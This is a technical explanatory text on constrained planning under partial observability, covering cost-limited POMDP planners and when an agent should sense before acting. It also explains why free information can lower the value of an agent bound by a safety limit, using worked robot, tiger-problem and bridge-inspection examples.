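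When ARCS stops, its policy is acceptable after every history and its reward is within a chosen error of the best possible. But ARCS may never stop. Its test uses the maximum cost over all beliefs, including those the agent will never hold, so a single high-cost belief can make a safe policy fail. Some problems would also require an infinitely deep search. If time runs out, ARCS can return the best policy it has found, along with the number of steps for which the limits are guaranteed to hold. It currently handles only one type of cost at a time.

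### Results on benchmark problems

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with several planners for constrained POMDPs, including the column generation method described earlier. They counted a violation whenever the allowance became negative during a run, which happens when the expected cost of the actions already taken exceeds the limit. Each planner had 300 seconds to compute a policy, or 300 seconds per action if it replanned at every step. ARCS had no violations in any of these problems:

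| Problem | Column generation: violations | Column generation: reward | With replanning: violations | With replanning: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0 | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 0.75 | −1.69 | 0.14 | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 201 states | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 3,201 states | 0.41 | 11.98 | 0.18 | 9.64 | 11.77 |
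| RockSample, 12,545 states | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.20 | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 1.03 |

In the Tunnels problem, three tunnels lead to rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and contain rocks with probabilities of 80%, 40% and 0%. The column generation policy entered the first tunnel about half the time even after observing rocks there. Its average cost was 1.01, almost exactly the limit of 1. ARCS never used the first tunnel and chose between the other two based on what it observed. Its average cost was 0.44, and its reward was 36% lower than column generation's. Raising the sensor's accuracy from 80% to 95% barely changed column generation's violation rate, which went from 0.50 to 0.49.

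Column generation was designed to keep the average cost, measured from the start, within the limit, and it roughly did so. These violation rates measure how often the best policy under that rule breaks a stricter one. They show that self-destructive behaviour is common in standard test problems, not just in the cave example.

A violation rate of zero also does not mean that actual costs stay within the limit, because the allowance is based on expected costs. Suppose a rover with a limit of 5 enters a tunnel that is 40% likely to be rocky, and rocks would cause damage of 10. Entering uses up 4 of the rover's allowance, so it does not count as a violation, even though the damage exceeds the limit in two runs out of five.

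Replanning reduced violations in five of the six problems and increased them in the sixth, the smallest RockSample problem. It eliminated them only in the simplified cave. Violations may persist because each new plan is again a constrained POMDP policy, which can offset a high cost in one branch with a low cost in another.

ARCS loses reward both because its rule is stricter and because it is slow, since it stores a separate entry for every history. The table doesn't show how much each contributes. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, high enough that it no longer mattered, ARCS found a policy with a value of 14.9 in the RockSample problem with 3,201 states. An ordinary POMDP planner found one with a value of 23.9 in the same time. With 247,809 states, neither ARCS nor column generation found a policy better than driving straight to the exit without examining a rock.

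### Separate prices for separate histories

Larger problems need online search, but the usual method has a related weakness. CC-POMCP, the tree-search planner from the section on average cost, applies a single Lagrange multiplier to its entire search tree. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, describe a problem in which the best plan takes a risky-looking first action and then a careful second one. The search avoids the first action when the multiplier is high, but when the multiplier is low, it takes that action and follows it with one that breaks the limit. It rarely explores the best plan at either setting.

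Recursive dual ascent gives each history its own multiplier. A new history starts with the multiplier of the history before it. The planner then estimates the remaining allowance as in an RC-POMDP. It raises the local multiplier if the expected cost from that history is higher than the allowance and lowers it if the cost is lower.

Stocco and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks and counted the runs whose cost exceeded the limit by the end:

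| Task | Runs | Violations, one multiplier | Violations, local multipliers | Reward, one multiplier | Reward, local multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 100 | 59% | 27% | −4.83 | −16.17 |
| Finding a position | 100 | 10% | 2% | 30.31 | 28.00 |
| Carbon storage | 10 | 80% | 90% | 3.90 | 3.93 |

In the second task, an agent has to find out where it is before heading for a goal. The planner with local multipliers chose the best first step in 82% of runs, compared with 65% without them. The carbon storage task allows no leaks, so one high multiplier is suitable everywhere, and local multipliers made little difference, just one run out of ten.

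The method searches better, but it does not guarantee that the policy stays within the cost limit after every history, or even at the start if the search stops early. It can also take longer to converge, because each multiplier must converge separately. Stocco and colleagues suggest that it could serve as an online planner for RC-POMDPs, which ARCS solves too slowly when they are large.

### Limits that start afresh

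Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also limit expected cost after every history, but they do not subtract the cost already incurred from the limit. Each state $s$ has its own limit $\theta(s)$, and whenever the agent is in $s$, its expected cost from then on must be at most $\theta(s)$. This suits a robot entering a crowded room, where the risk to people should be low however careful the robot was in the corridor. If past cost were subtracted, a robot that had incurred little cost in the corridor could take more risk in the room than one that had incurred more.

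An agent under these limits may need to remember how it reached its current state, even if it can see that state perfectly. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where it can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. If the agent decides only by its current state, it must always refuse the reward, because otherwise it would break the limit in state 1. If it remembers where it started, it can accept the reward when it started in state 2.

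Memory also makes planning easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably does not exist. With memory allowed, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, and this policy exceeds each limit by at most a small, chosen amount. The algorithm approximates the set of reward and cost pairs that the agent can attain from each state, so the agent only has to remember the pair it is currently aiming for.

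Their method requires a finite number of states that the agent can see. In a POMDP, beliefs would replace the states, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. Researchers still use the limit on expected cost measured from the start for partially observed problems, as in the 2026 learning algorithm of Zaccaria and colleagues.

### Limits on every run

A payoff floor, as defined by Chatterjee and colleagues, applies to each possible run separately, so a good result in one run can never make up for a bad result in another. An RC-POMDP rules out such compensation between histories, but it still averages over the states that the agent cannot tell apart. The original cave, where tunnel B is certainly clear, shows the difference. Suppose the rover takes one reading and a limit of 5 applies in one of three ways:

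| What must stay within 5 | After "rocky" | After "clear" | Runs with damage of 10 | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost from the start | Tunnel A | Tunnel A | 50% | 5 |
| Expected cost after every history | Tunnel B | Tunnel A | 10% | 1 |
| Actual cost of every run | Tunnel B | Tunnel B | 0 | 0 |

Ho and colleagues consider the last rule too conservative for most problems with hidden states. In their example, the rover's noisy sensor can never rule out rocks, so the rover would have to avoid tunnel A even after a hundred readings of "clear". The middle rule lets it enter after one such reading. Whether that is an advantage depends on the rover's ability to survive the damage.

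A policy with a payoff floor still has to keep track of the past. The mining robot with a floor of 5 tries safe mode twice and then uses the sensor. If it replanned after every failure with the floor reset to 5, the floor would always allow one more attempt in safe mode. The robot would then never use the sensor, and in an unlucky run it could earn nothing. It avoids this by updating the payoff it still needs, which it can calculate from its own history without knowing what it would have earned if its luck had been different.

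## When it is best to sense before acting

Whether an agent should sense before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be and on the kind of limit the agent has to respect. For example, the mining robot with a payoff floor of 5 uses its sensor only after two failures in safe mode, and without a floor it never uses the sensor. In the simplest case, there is no limit and the agent chooses between guessing and checking first.

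### The rule without a constraint

Suppose an agent faces one of two types and gives the likelier one a probability of $p$. If it acts at once, it earns $R$ when it has picked the right type and loses $L$ when it has not. It can instead spend one step on a perfect sensor and then act without error. Acting at once is worth $pR - (1-p)L$ on average and sensing first is worth $\gamma R$, so the agent should act at once only if

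$$p \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma R + L}{R + L}.$$

With a reward of 100 and a discount factor of 1/2, this threshold is 0.5 if there is no penalty for a mistake, 0.75 if the penalty is 100 and 0.95 if it is 900. The more likely type always has a probability of at least 0.5, so an agent that faces no penalty has no reason to sense in this example. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same agent would sense whenever the probability of the more likely type was below 0.95.

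Rearranging the inequality shows what the agent is weighing. It should sense if

$$(1-p)(R+L) \ >\ (1-\gamma)R.$$

The left side is the value of information, meaning the best value attainable with an observation minus the best attainable without it. Here it equals the chance that the guess would be wrong, multiplied by the difference between success and failure. The right side is the value lost by waiting one step. If measuring incurs a fee instead of a delay, the fee replaces the right side. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) gives an example with a reward of 1, no loss and a belief of 0.8. Guessing earns 0.8 on average and measuring first for a fee of $c$ earns $1-c$, so measuring is worthwhile if $c$ is at most 0.2.

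An observation has no value unless it could change what the agent does. For example, the cave sensor from the first section is right 80% of the time. If the mining robot could take only one reading before guessing, that reading would be worthless. The robot's prior odds are 9 to 1 for type 1, and a reading of "type 2" only reduces them to 9 to 4, so it would still guess type 1. It would take two readings of "type 2" to change its guess.

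With a noisy sensor, the agent also has to decide when to stop. In *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Ahmad and Yu (2013) study a searcher that looks for a target in three places and is penalized for time, errors and moving its gaze. The best policy divides the possible beliefs into a region where the searcher stops and answers and a region where it keeps looking. The stopping region grows when the penalty for time increases. It also grows when the observations become noisier, because each further look is then less useful, so a searcher with a poor sensor should stop at a lower level of confidence.

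### When there is a safe alternative

Suppose the agent also has a safe mode that works on either type with probability $q$ and changes nothing when it fails. Using safe mode until it works has a value $v$ that satisfies

$$v = qR + (1-q)\gamma v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{qR}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

Sensing first is worth $\gamma R$, which is more than $v$ only if $q < \gamma/(1+\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 1/2, sensing is better only if safe mode succeeds less than one time in three. The mining robot's safe mode succeeds 60% of the time, so the robot never senses unless a constraint requires it. A larger penalty for failure can make the robot choose safe mode over guessing, but it doesn't affect the choice between safe mode and sensing, because neither ever leads to a wrong guess.

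Even for a very patient agent, a safe mode that works at least half the time is better than a perfect sensor that takes one step. Sensing and then acting takes exactly two steps. A safe mode with a success rate of one half also takes two steps on average, but the variation in timing increases the expected discounted reward. For example, with a discount factor of 1/2, a reward that is equally likely to arrive after one or three steps is worth 25% more than the same reward after exactly two steps.

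### How each constraint moves the rule

A robot with a payoff floor must sense when one more failure would make the floor unreachable. Under Chatterjee and colleagues' test for allowed actions, it may use safe mode while its remaining requirement is at most 12.5, and it must sense when the requirement is above 12.5 and at most 25. The requirement starts equal to the floor, so the robot senses first exactly when the floor is above 12.5 and at most 25.

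Whether the robot has to sense doesn't depend on the probability of type 1. If its floor is 20, it has to sense even when it is 99.9999% sure of the type, and sensing halves its average payoff from about 50 to 25.

When the constraint limits the average failure rate, the probability of each type matters again. Suppose the robot has no safe mode, so it must either guess type 1 or sense, and it may fail in at most 5% of runs on average. As in the column generation example, the best policy then senses at random half the time and averages 35. In general, if type 2 has probability $\varepsilon$ and the limit is $c$, the robot senses with probability $1 - c/\varepsilon$, or never if $\varepsilon$ is at most $c$.

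A robot that senses on the toss of a coin may seem odd, since its belief is the same either way. If the limit applies after every history, as in the recursively constrained model of the previous section, the coin no longer helps. The robot then always senses when type 2 has a probability above 5%, and its average falls from 35 to 25. The following table compares the rules for a robot without safe mode:

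| Requirement | Type 2 has a 10% chance | Type 2 has a 4% chance | Type 2 has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, mistakes cost nothing | Never senses | Never senses | Never senses |
| Best average, mistakes cost 900 | Always senses | Never senses | Never senses |
| Failure in at most 5% of runs on average | Senses half the time | Never senses | Never senses |
| At most a 5% chance of failure after every history | Always senses | Never senses | Never senses |
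| A payoff floor above 0 and up to 25 | Always senses | Always senses | Always senses |

### How many readings a noisy sensor needs

Suppose now that the robot has only the 80% sensor, that both types are equally likely, and that it may not act until the chance of a mistake is at most 5%, which requires odds of at least 19 to 1. Each reading multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so only the difference between the number of readings for each type matters. A lead of two readings gives odds of only 16 to 1, so the robot must wait for a lead of three, which gives 64 to 1.

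Waiting for a lead of three takes about 4.8 readings on average, and the robot is wrong only 1.5% of the time. It cannot use the rest of its 5% allowance because readings come in whole numbers. If the limit covered only the average over all runs, the robot could choose at random, before its first reading, to stop at a lead of two about 80% of the time and at three otherwise. It would then be wrong in exactly 5% of runs and need only about 3.3 readings on average.

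Prior odds shift the two stopping points. If the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 for type 1, it needs a lead of one reading before it may mine for type 1 and a lead of four before it may mine for type 2.

A limit on errors also reverses the effect of noise that Ahmad and Yu found. With a sensor that is right only 60% of the time, each reading changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. The robot needs a lead of eight, which takes about 37 readings on average. An agent that maximises its average payoff would stop sensing much sooner and guess, but a robot with a limit must keep sensing, even if the delay makes the ore almost worthless.

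### The tiger problem

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced the best-known example of noisy sensing, the tiger problem, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). A tiger is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. In the version that Sutton and Barto describe in *Partial Observability*, the agent hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and otherwise hears it behind the wrong one. The usual payoffs are 10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger and −1 for each listen.

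Each sound changes the odds by a factor of $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7. For simplicity, suppose the problem ends when the agent opens a door and there is no discounting. The agent's policy then amounts to a choice of how large a lead it requires before it opens a door:

| Lead required | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of times it listens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 |
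| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.097% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The policy with the best average score waits for a lead of three before opening a door. A rule that allows opening the tiger's door in at most 1% of runs changes nothing, because this policy already satisfies it. Waiting for a lead of four meets a limit of 0.1%, but lowers the average score by about 1 point. Listening can satisfy any limit above zero, because a longer lead always makes a mistake less likely.

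No amount of listening can reduce the probability of releasing the tiger to zero. Either sound is possible wherever the tiger is, so the belief support always contains both doors, and opening either one might release the tiger. The only way to guarantee that the tiger is never released is to keep listening forever, taking the penalty for each listen. A designer who wants a hard guarantee in a problem like this needs a different sensor.

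An imperfect sensor can still be enough to guarantee safety. Suppose the agent sometimes hears nothing but never hears the tiger behind the wrong door. After a single sound, it knows where the tiger is and can safely open the other door. But it might hear nothing for a very long time, so it can guarantee that it will never meet the tiger but not that it will ever get the treasure. For a hard guarantee, eliminating false readings therefore helps more than making all errors rarer.

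### Why some planners undervalue sensing

Exact planning is usually too slow, and some popular shortcuts handle information badly. The best known is QMDP, from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995). It first solves the problem as if the agent could see every state, which gives a value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the agent's belief and picks the action with the highest average:

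$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

This planner accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that the agent will know the state from the next step on, so a sensor would add nothing. Sutton and Barto point out that such a planner cannot produce policies that act to gain information.

In the tiger problem, QMDP nevertheless listens, but only because listening is the one harmless way to let a step pass. It assumes the tiger's location will be known one step later, so it values listening at $-1 + 10 = 9$. Opening a door is worth 6.7 with a lead of two and 9.4 with a lead of three, so QMDP waits for a lead of three, which happens to be the best policy.

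Suppose we add an action that does nothing and has zero reward. QMDP values it at 10, more than listening or opening a door, because the method assumes that the agent will know the state after any action, even though only listening provides information about it. After the agent does nothing for a step, its belief is still evenly split, so it does nothing again. It never listens and earns 0, while the best policy still earns 5.2.

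Krale and colleagues keep QMDP's speed but repair this fault for problems in which the agent can pay to see the exact state after any action. Their method chooses the physical action as QMDP would. It then decides separately whether to measure, by calculating the measuring value

$$MV(b,a) = -c + \gamma \sum_{s} b'(s)\Big[\max_{\tilde a} Q(s,\tilde a) - Q(s,\tilde a_b)\Big].$$

Here $b'$ is the predicted belief after action $a$, and $\tilde a_b$ is the action the agent would take next if it did not measure. The bracketed term is the agent's gain from knowing that the state is $s$. The agent measures if the average gain is at least the measurement fee $c$.

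The method can still choose the wrong physical action, because it ignores the cost of the measurements that the action will make necessary. Krale and colleagues describe a choice between a path on which the agent always knows what to do and one that yields slightly more reward but requires a measurement at every step. Their method takes the second path. They prove that no case is worse than this, so the loss never exceeds the total cost of measuring at every step, which is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. With a measurement cost $c$ of 0.05 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, the bound is 1. This guarantees little when the largest reward is also 1, as in some of their tests, but the actual losses there were smaller.

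### Experiments with costly measurement

Krale and colleagues tested learning algorithms that start without a model of the problem. In the first test, an action leads to a good state 80% of the time and to a bad one otherwise. The agent can then finish, which earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, or go back and try again. Without measuring, it cannot tell the two states apart and earns 0.8 on average. If it measures after each attempt and finishes only in the good state, it always earns 1 but needs 1.25 measurements on average. Measuring is worthwhile if $1 - 1.25c$ is at least 0.8, or $c \le 0.16$. This threshold is lower than the 0.2 in the earlier example because the agent may need more than one measurement.

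The table gives the average return after fees for three of the algorithms, with the number of measurements per episode in brackets, next to the best possible return:

| Fee | Best possible | Dyna-ATMQ (uses the measuring value) | Learn a model, then plan | AMRL-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.94 (1.18) | 0.82 (0) |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.81 (0) | 0.80 (0) |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 (0.16) | 0.79 (0) | 0.78 (0) |

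The averages cover only five repetitions, which is presumably why one return is slightly above the best possible. AMRL-Q never measures once it has finished learning, whatever the fee. It updates its estimates for measuring and not measuring with the same outcome but subtracts the fee only from the estimate for measuring, so measuring always looks worse. The other algorithms also measured too little, stopping at some fees below 0.16, where measuring would still have been worthwhile.

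In the second test, the agent had to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and each measurement reduced its reward by 0.05. When every move went as planned, all the algorithms reached the goal every time, and the new ones did so without measuring. When the agent sometimes slid one square too far, a version of the new algorithm without extra simulated training earned 0.75 with 2.65 measurements per episode, compared with about 0.4 for the older methods. When most moves went in an unintended direction, no algorithm earned more than 0.04. Measuring helps most when the agent is often wrong about its position but can still correct its course.

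Choosing when to measure can also reduce sensing costs when the agent only has to track the state. In *Nonlinear POMDPs for Active State Tracking with Sensing Costs*, Zois and Mitra (2014) used body-worn sensors to detect a person's activity. Compared with always dividing the measurements equally among the sensors, their strategies cut sensing costs by up to 60%, with a detection error of 4%. Zois and Mitra also give conditions for two-state problems under which a fixed choice of sensor is best at every belief, so the agent gains nothing by adapting.

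Sometimes the limit applies to the sensing itself. *Online Active Perception for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Limited Budget* (Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) considers a robot that can ask passing drones for help finding its position, but whose budget allows only a few reports per step. Finding the best set of reports within the budget is NP-hard. The paper shows that repeatedly adding the report with the most information per unit of budget obtains at least $1 - 1/\sqrt e$, or about 39%, of the information in the best set. The guarantee requires the reports' errors to be independent.

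Gathering the most information does not always give the best payoff. Ahmad and Yu compared their searcher with one that gathers as much information as possible. The two behaved almost identically when moving the gaze carried no penalty. When it did, the information-maximizing searcher was about as accurate but moved its gaze much more often, because its objective did not include the penalty. It also had no stopping rule of its own, so Ahmad and Yu had to set one.

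### When sensing does harm

So far, sensing has cost only time or money. Suppose instead that the mining robot's sensor has a probability $\delta$ of wrecking the robot, with the same loss $L$ as a wrong guess. For an agent that maximises its average, this multiplies the threshold for acting at once by $1-\delta$:

$$p \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\frac{\gamma R + L}{R+L}.$$

With a loss of 900 and a 2% chance of a wreck, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.931, so the robot senses slightly less often.

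Under a payoff floor, which requires a minimum payoff in every possible outcome, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a wreck makes the sensor useless. As with the drill that might break, no policy can guarantee a positive payoff.

A limit on average failures has the opposite effect from what one might expect, because a riskier sensor can make the robot sense more often. Take the robot without safe mode again, with a belief of 0.9, no extra loss for failure and a failure limit of 5%. If it senses with probability $x$, it fails with probability $0.1(1-x) + \delta x$. To stay within the limit it must sense with probability at least

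$$x = \frac{0.05}{0.1-\delta}.$$

If the sensor is perfectly safe, the robot must sense 50% of the time. If sensing has a 2% chance of causing a wreck, this rises to 62.5%, because sensing uses up some of the permitted risk and leaves less for guessing. The average payoff falls from 35 to about 32.2. If the chance of a wreck is 5%, the robot must always sense, and above that no policy is acceptable.

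Measuring can also do harm gradually. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study an app called HeartSteps that encourages people to walk. It can send a survey to find out how committed a user is to being active, but too many surveys make users lose interest, and its walking suggestions then have less effect. Let $V_1$ be the value of the best next action after a measurement and $V_0$ its value without one. Gao and colleagues divide the benefit of measuring at belief $b$ into two parts:

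$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[V_1(s) - V_0(s)\big]}_{\text{effect on the future}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[V_0(s)\big] - V_0(b)}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}.$$

The second part, the gain from the information itself, is never negative for an agent that only maximises its average (a constrained agent can lose even from information it gets without spending a step, as the next section explains). The first part, the effect of spending a step on sensing, can be negative and may outweigh that gain. For example, if the mining robot knew the type without having to sense it, its value would rise from 45 to 50. But spending a step on sensing lowers that 50 to 25, so sensing reduces the robot's value by 20 overall.

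Gao and colleagues simulated the app with models of 42 real participants and compared always sending the survey, never sending it and learning when to send it. When surveys did no harm, always sending them was best, and the learning method did almost as well. At the highest level of harm they tried, never sending them was best. At an intermediate level, the learning method did clearly better than both, provided the user's commitment had enough influence on whether a suggestion would help. When commitment had little influence, never sending surveys was better, since the answers would rarely have changed what the app did.

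### Sensing for safety

An agent with a safety limit needs to know only the parts of its state that affect safety. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, apply this idea to a monitor that watches a robot carry a chemical through a building with 45 locations. The monitor can query one of ten sensors at each step, and a sensor misses what is there 15% of the time. The monitor chooses queries that reduce its uncertainty about whether the robot will break a safety rule within the next $k$ steps, rather than about the robot's exact location. Each query carries a penalty, which is higher when the monitor switches sensors.

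Udupa and Fu measured the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. For predictions one step ahead, the monitor scored 0.056, compared with 0.179 for random queries and 0.015 for a monitor that could see everything. Fifteen steps ahead, the scores were 0.140, 0.201 and 0.112. The monitor's query cost was also 12–15% lower than that of random querying. But random querying is easy to beat, and the experiment did not compare the monitor with one that chooses queries to locate the robot, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from asking specifically about safety. The monitor only makes predictions, so its warnings are useful only if something else can act on them.

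*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) studies tasks in which a robot does its sensing in places where sensing is dangerous. In the first task, a robot starts somewhere between −10 and 10 on a line and has to reach the middle without going past 10. Its position readings are most accurate at the edge of the forbidden area, so to find out where it is, it has to approach that edge before it knows how close it is. The second task is similar but takes place in two dimensions, with an antenna that gives the robot only its distance.

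Their system has three controllers. The first heads for the goal as if the robot were at its average estimated position. The second changes this course as little as possible while making sure that uncertainty is expected to keep falling. The third is a safety filter, which corrects any movement that would take too many of the robot's possible positions into the forbidden area. Vahs and colleagues ran each combination 100 times:

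| Controllers | Line: reached the goal | Line: stayed safe | Plane: reached the goal | Plane: stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 51% | 100% | 53% | 37% |
| Goal and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| Goal and information gathering | 100% | 3% | 97% | 41% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

Without the safety filter, the robot learned where it was but almost always entered the forbidden area on the line. With the filter but no information gathering, it stayed safe but often could not reach the goal. The filter and information gathering work well together because each accurate reading rules out some possible positions, which lets the filter permit the next movement. The best of the tree-search planners in the comparison succeeded in 56% of runs on the line and none on the plane. Those planners limit expected cost, and Vahs and colleagues had to give them rewards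 and costs based on distance, so the comparison is not entirely equal.

A third task shows the effect of delaying sensing. The robot can find its position only by bumping into walls, and a setting determines how quickly it must reduce its uncertainty. When it had to reduce it quickly, the robot travelled 7.2 metres on average, reached the goal in 96% of runs and stayed safe in 97%. With a looser setting, it could wait for a wall that was on its way. It then travelled 4.2 metres and reached the goal just as often, but stayed safe in only 88% of runs. With the loosest setting, it travelled 3.1 metres and reached the goal in only 82% of runs.

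A safety filter can also stop a robot from gathering the information it needs to move safely. In one run, the robot's possible positions formed separate clusters after a bump, and every movement towards the goal would have taken one of these clusters through a forbidden area. The filter stopped the robot, which learned nothing more while it stood still. Vahs and colleagues had the robot switch to the most informative direction after one second without progress. This worked here, but they do not prove that it always will. They also used the system on a real robot that floats on air bearings, which bumped into a wall to find its position before entering a narrow passage.

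A strict safety limit can prevent the sensing needed to meet it. In the task with the walls, Vahs and colleagues had to lower the required probability of safety between measurements from 99% to 90%, because the robot was so uncertain at first that it would not have moved otherwise. The guarantee for a whole run is this probability raised to the power of the number of measurements. A ten-second run has 50 measurements, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe is only about 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87–97% of the simulations.

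## When free information lowers a constrained agent's value

In the previous section, sensing caused a delay, required a fee or risked damage. When sensing has no such drawback, an agent that only maximises its average payoff never does worse by observing first. An agent with a safety limit can do worse, because what it learns may make its best action unacceptable.

### Good's theorem

The standard proof that free information never hurts is in a three-page note by the statistician I. J. Good, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved the same result decades earlier, in a note that appeared only long after his death, as Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Suppose an agent has to choose one act from a list and can first learn the answer to some question. Good's theorem is that learning the answer first is at least as good on average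 as choosing straight away. The proof needs these premises:

- The observation is free, which excludes lost time and lost opportunities as well as fees.
- Looking does not change what any act would achieve.
- The possible answers exclude one another, and the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule on the one it receives.
- The agent then chooses the available act with the highest expected utility.
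- Every act on the original list is still available after the agent has looked.

The mining robot without a safe mode can illustrate the argument. It believes with probability 0.9 that the ore is type 1. It can guess the type and mine, or spend a step on its perfect sensor and be sure of 25. Now suppose it first receives a free signal that names the correct type 80% of the time. The signal is "type 1" in 74% of runs and "type 2" in 26%. This table splits each action's average payoff between those two cases:

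| Action | Part earned when the signal is "type 1" | Part earned when the signal is "type 2" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mining | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Type-2 mining | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Perfect sensor, then mining | 18.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

Without the signal, the robot has to pick a single row, and the best total is 45. With the signal, it can pick the best entry in each column. No row can have a higher total than the column maxima combined, because each entry in the row is at most the maximum of its column. In symbols,

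$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\ \ \ge\ \ \max_a \sum_o \Pr(o)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o],$$

where $o$ is the signal and $U(a)$ the payoff of action $a$. For the robot, the column maxima are 36 and 9, which again add up to 45. As the previous section showed, one such reading never changes the robot's guess, so it is worth nothing, but it does no harm either.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to most of the premises. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a summary of the novel's plot. Reading the summary removes the suspense, so it changes what choosing the novel achieves. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use an unmarked clock with 60 possible positions for its single hand. A glance tells the agent where the hand is to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent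 learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "even", and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so an agent who looks first is certain to lose 60 cents. In this example, the possible pieces of evidence overlap, and the agent cannot tell exactly which one it has received.

A safety limit can instead violate the premise that every act stays available. Good's agent can always ignore the signal and act as it would have without it, but a constrained agent may not be allowed to do this.

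### A signal that lowers the robot's payoff

Suppose that, given its current belief, the robot may never take an action with a failure probability above 0.1. Without the signal, type-1 mining fails with probability exactly 0.1, so the robot can mine immediately and average 45.

If the signal is "type 1", the chance that the ore is really type 2 falls to $0.02/0.74$, or 2.7%, and the robot mines. If the signal is "type 2", that chance rises to $0.08/0.26$, or 30.8%. Type-1 mining is then forbidden, and type-2 mining would be even worse, so the robot has to use the perfect sensor. This replaces the entry of 9 in the table above with 6.5. The robot's average falls to $36 + 6.5 = 42.5$, so it would give up as much as 2.5 to avoid receiving the signal.

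Choosing an action at random can reduce the loss if the limit applies to the chance of failure as calculated before the random draw. After "type 2", the robot could mine for type 1 with probability $0.1/0.308 = 0.325$ and otherwise use the sensor. That raises its average to about 43.3, still below 45. If the limit applies again after the draw, as in the recursively constrained model, randomizing doesn't raise the average above 42.5.

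The effect of the signal depends heavily on where the limit lies. For policies without lotteries, the possibilities are:

| Highest failure probability allowed at any belief | Average without the signal | Average with the signal | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.7% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| From 2.7% to just under 10% | 25 | 42.5 | +17.5 |
| From 10% to just under 30.8% | 45 | 42.5 | −2.5 |
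| 30.8% or more | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The signal raises the robot's expected value by 17.5 if the limit is 9.9%, but lowers it if the limit is 10%. It does not change the expected value of an unconstrained robot.

Free information can lower the robot's value because that value is not a convex function of its belief. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) notes that more information never makes an agent worse off if and only if the agent's value is convex in its belief. Without constraints, the value is always convex, because it is the maximum of several straight lines, one for each act. A signal replaces one belief with several that average to it, and the average height of a convex curve at those points is never below its height at the original belief. Under the limit of 0.1, the robot's value jumps from 25 to 45 when its belief in type 1 reaches 0.9. The robot starts at the top of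 this jump, and an unfavourable signal drops it to the bottom.

### Owners who would rather not inspect

The same jump occurs in maintaining bridges and other structures, where regulations require repairs once the probability of damage is too high. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, model an owner who must follow such a rule. They prove that if the value function is not convex in the owner's belief, there is some belief and some signal for which free information is harmful.

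In their example, a component is intact, damaged or failed. A failure costs 1, and a repair costs the owner 0.5. The regulator puts the cost of a repair at only 0.25, so it requires one when the probability of damage exceeds 35%. Without this rule, the owner would wait until the probability reached about 60%. If the probability is just below 35%, a free but noisy inspection is worth about −0.08 to the owner, because it might force a repair that the owner considers premature. If the probability is just above 35%, the owner values even a very noisy inspection highly, because a good result would lift the obligation to repair.

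The harm can build up over time. If a free inspection is available at every step, the owner loses an average of 0.16 over the whole process, or 16% of the cost of a failure. These figures assume that the owner must share every result with the regulator. An owner who could inspect in secret could ignore the result and avoid the loss, but the regulator would lose much of its control.

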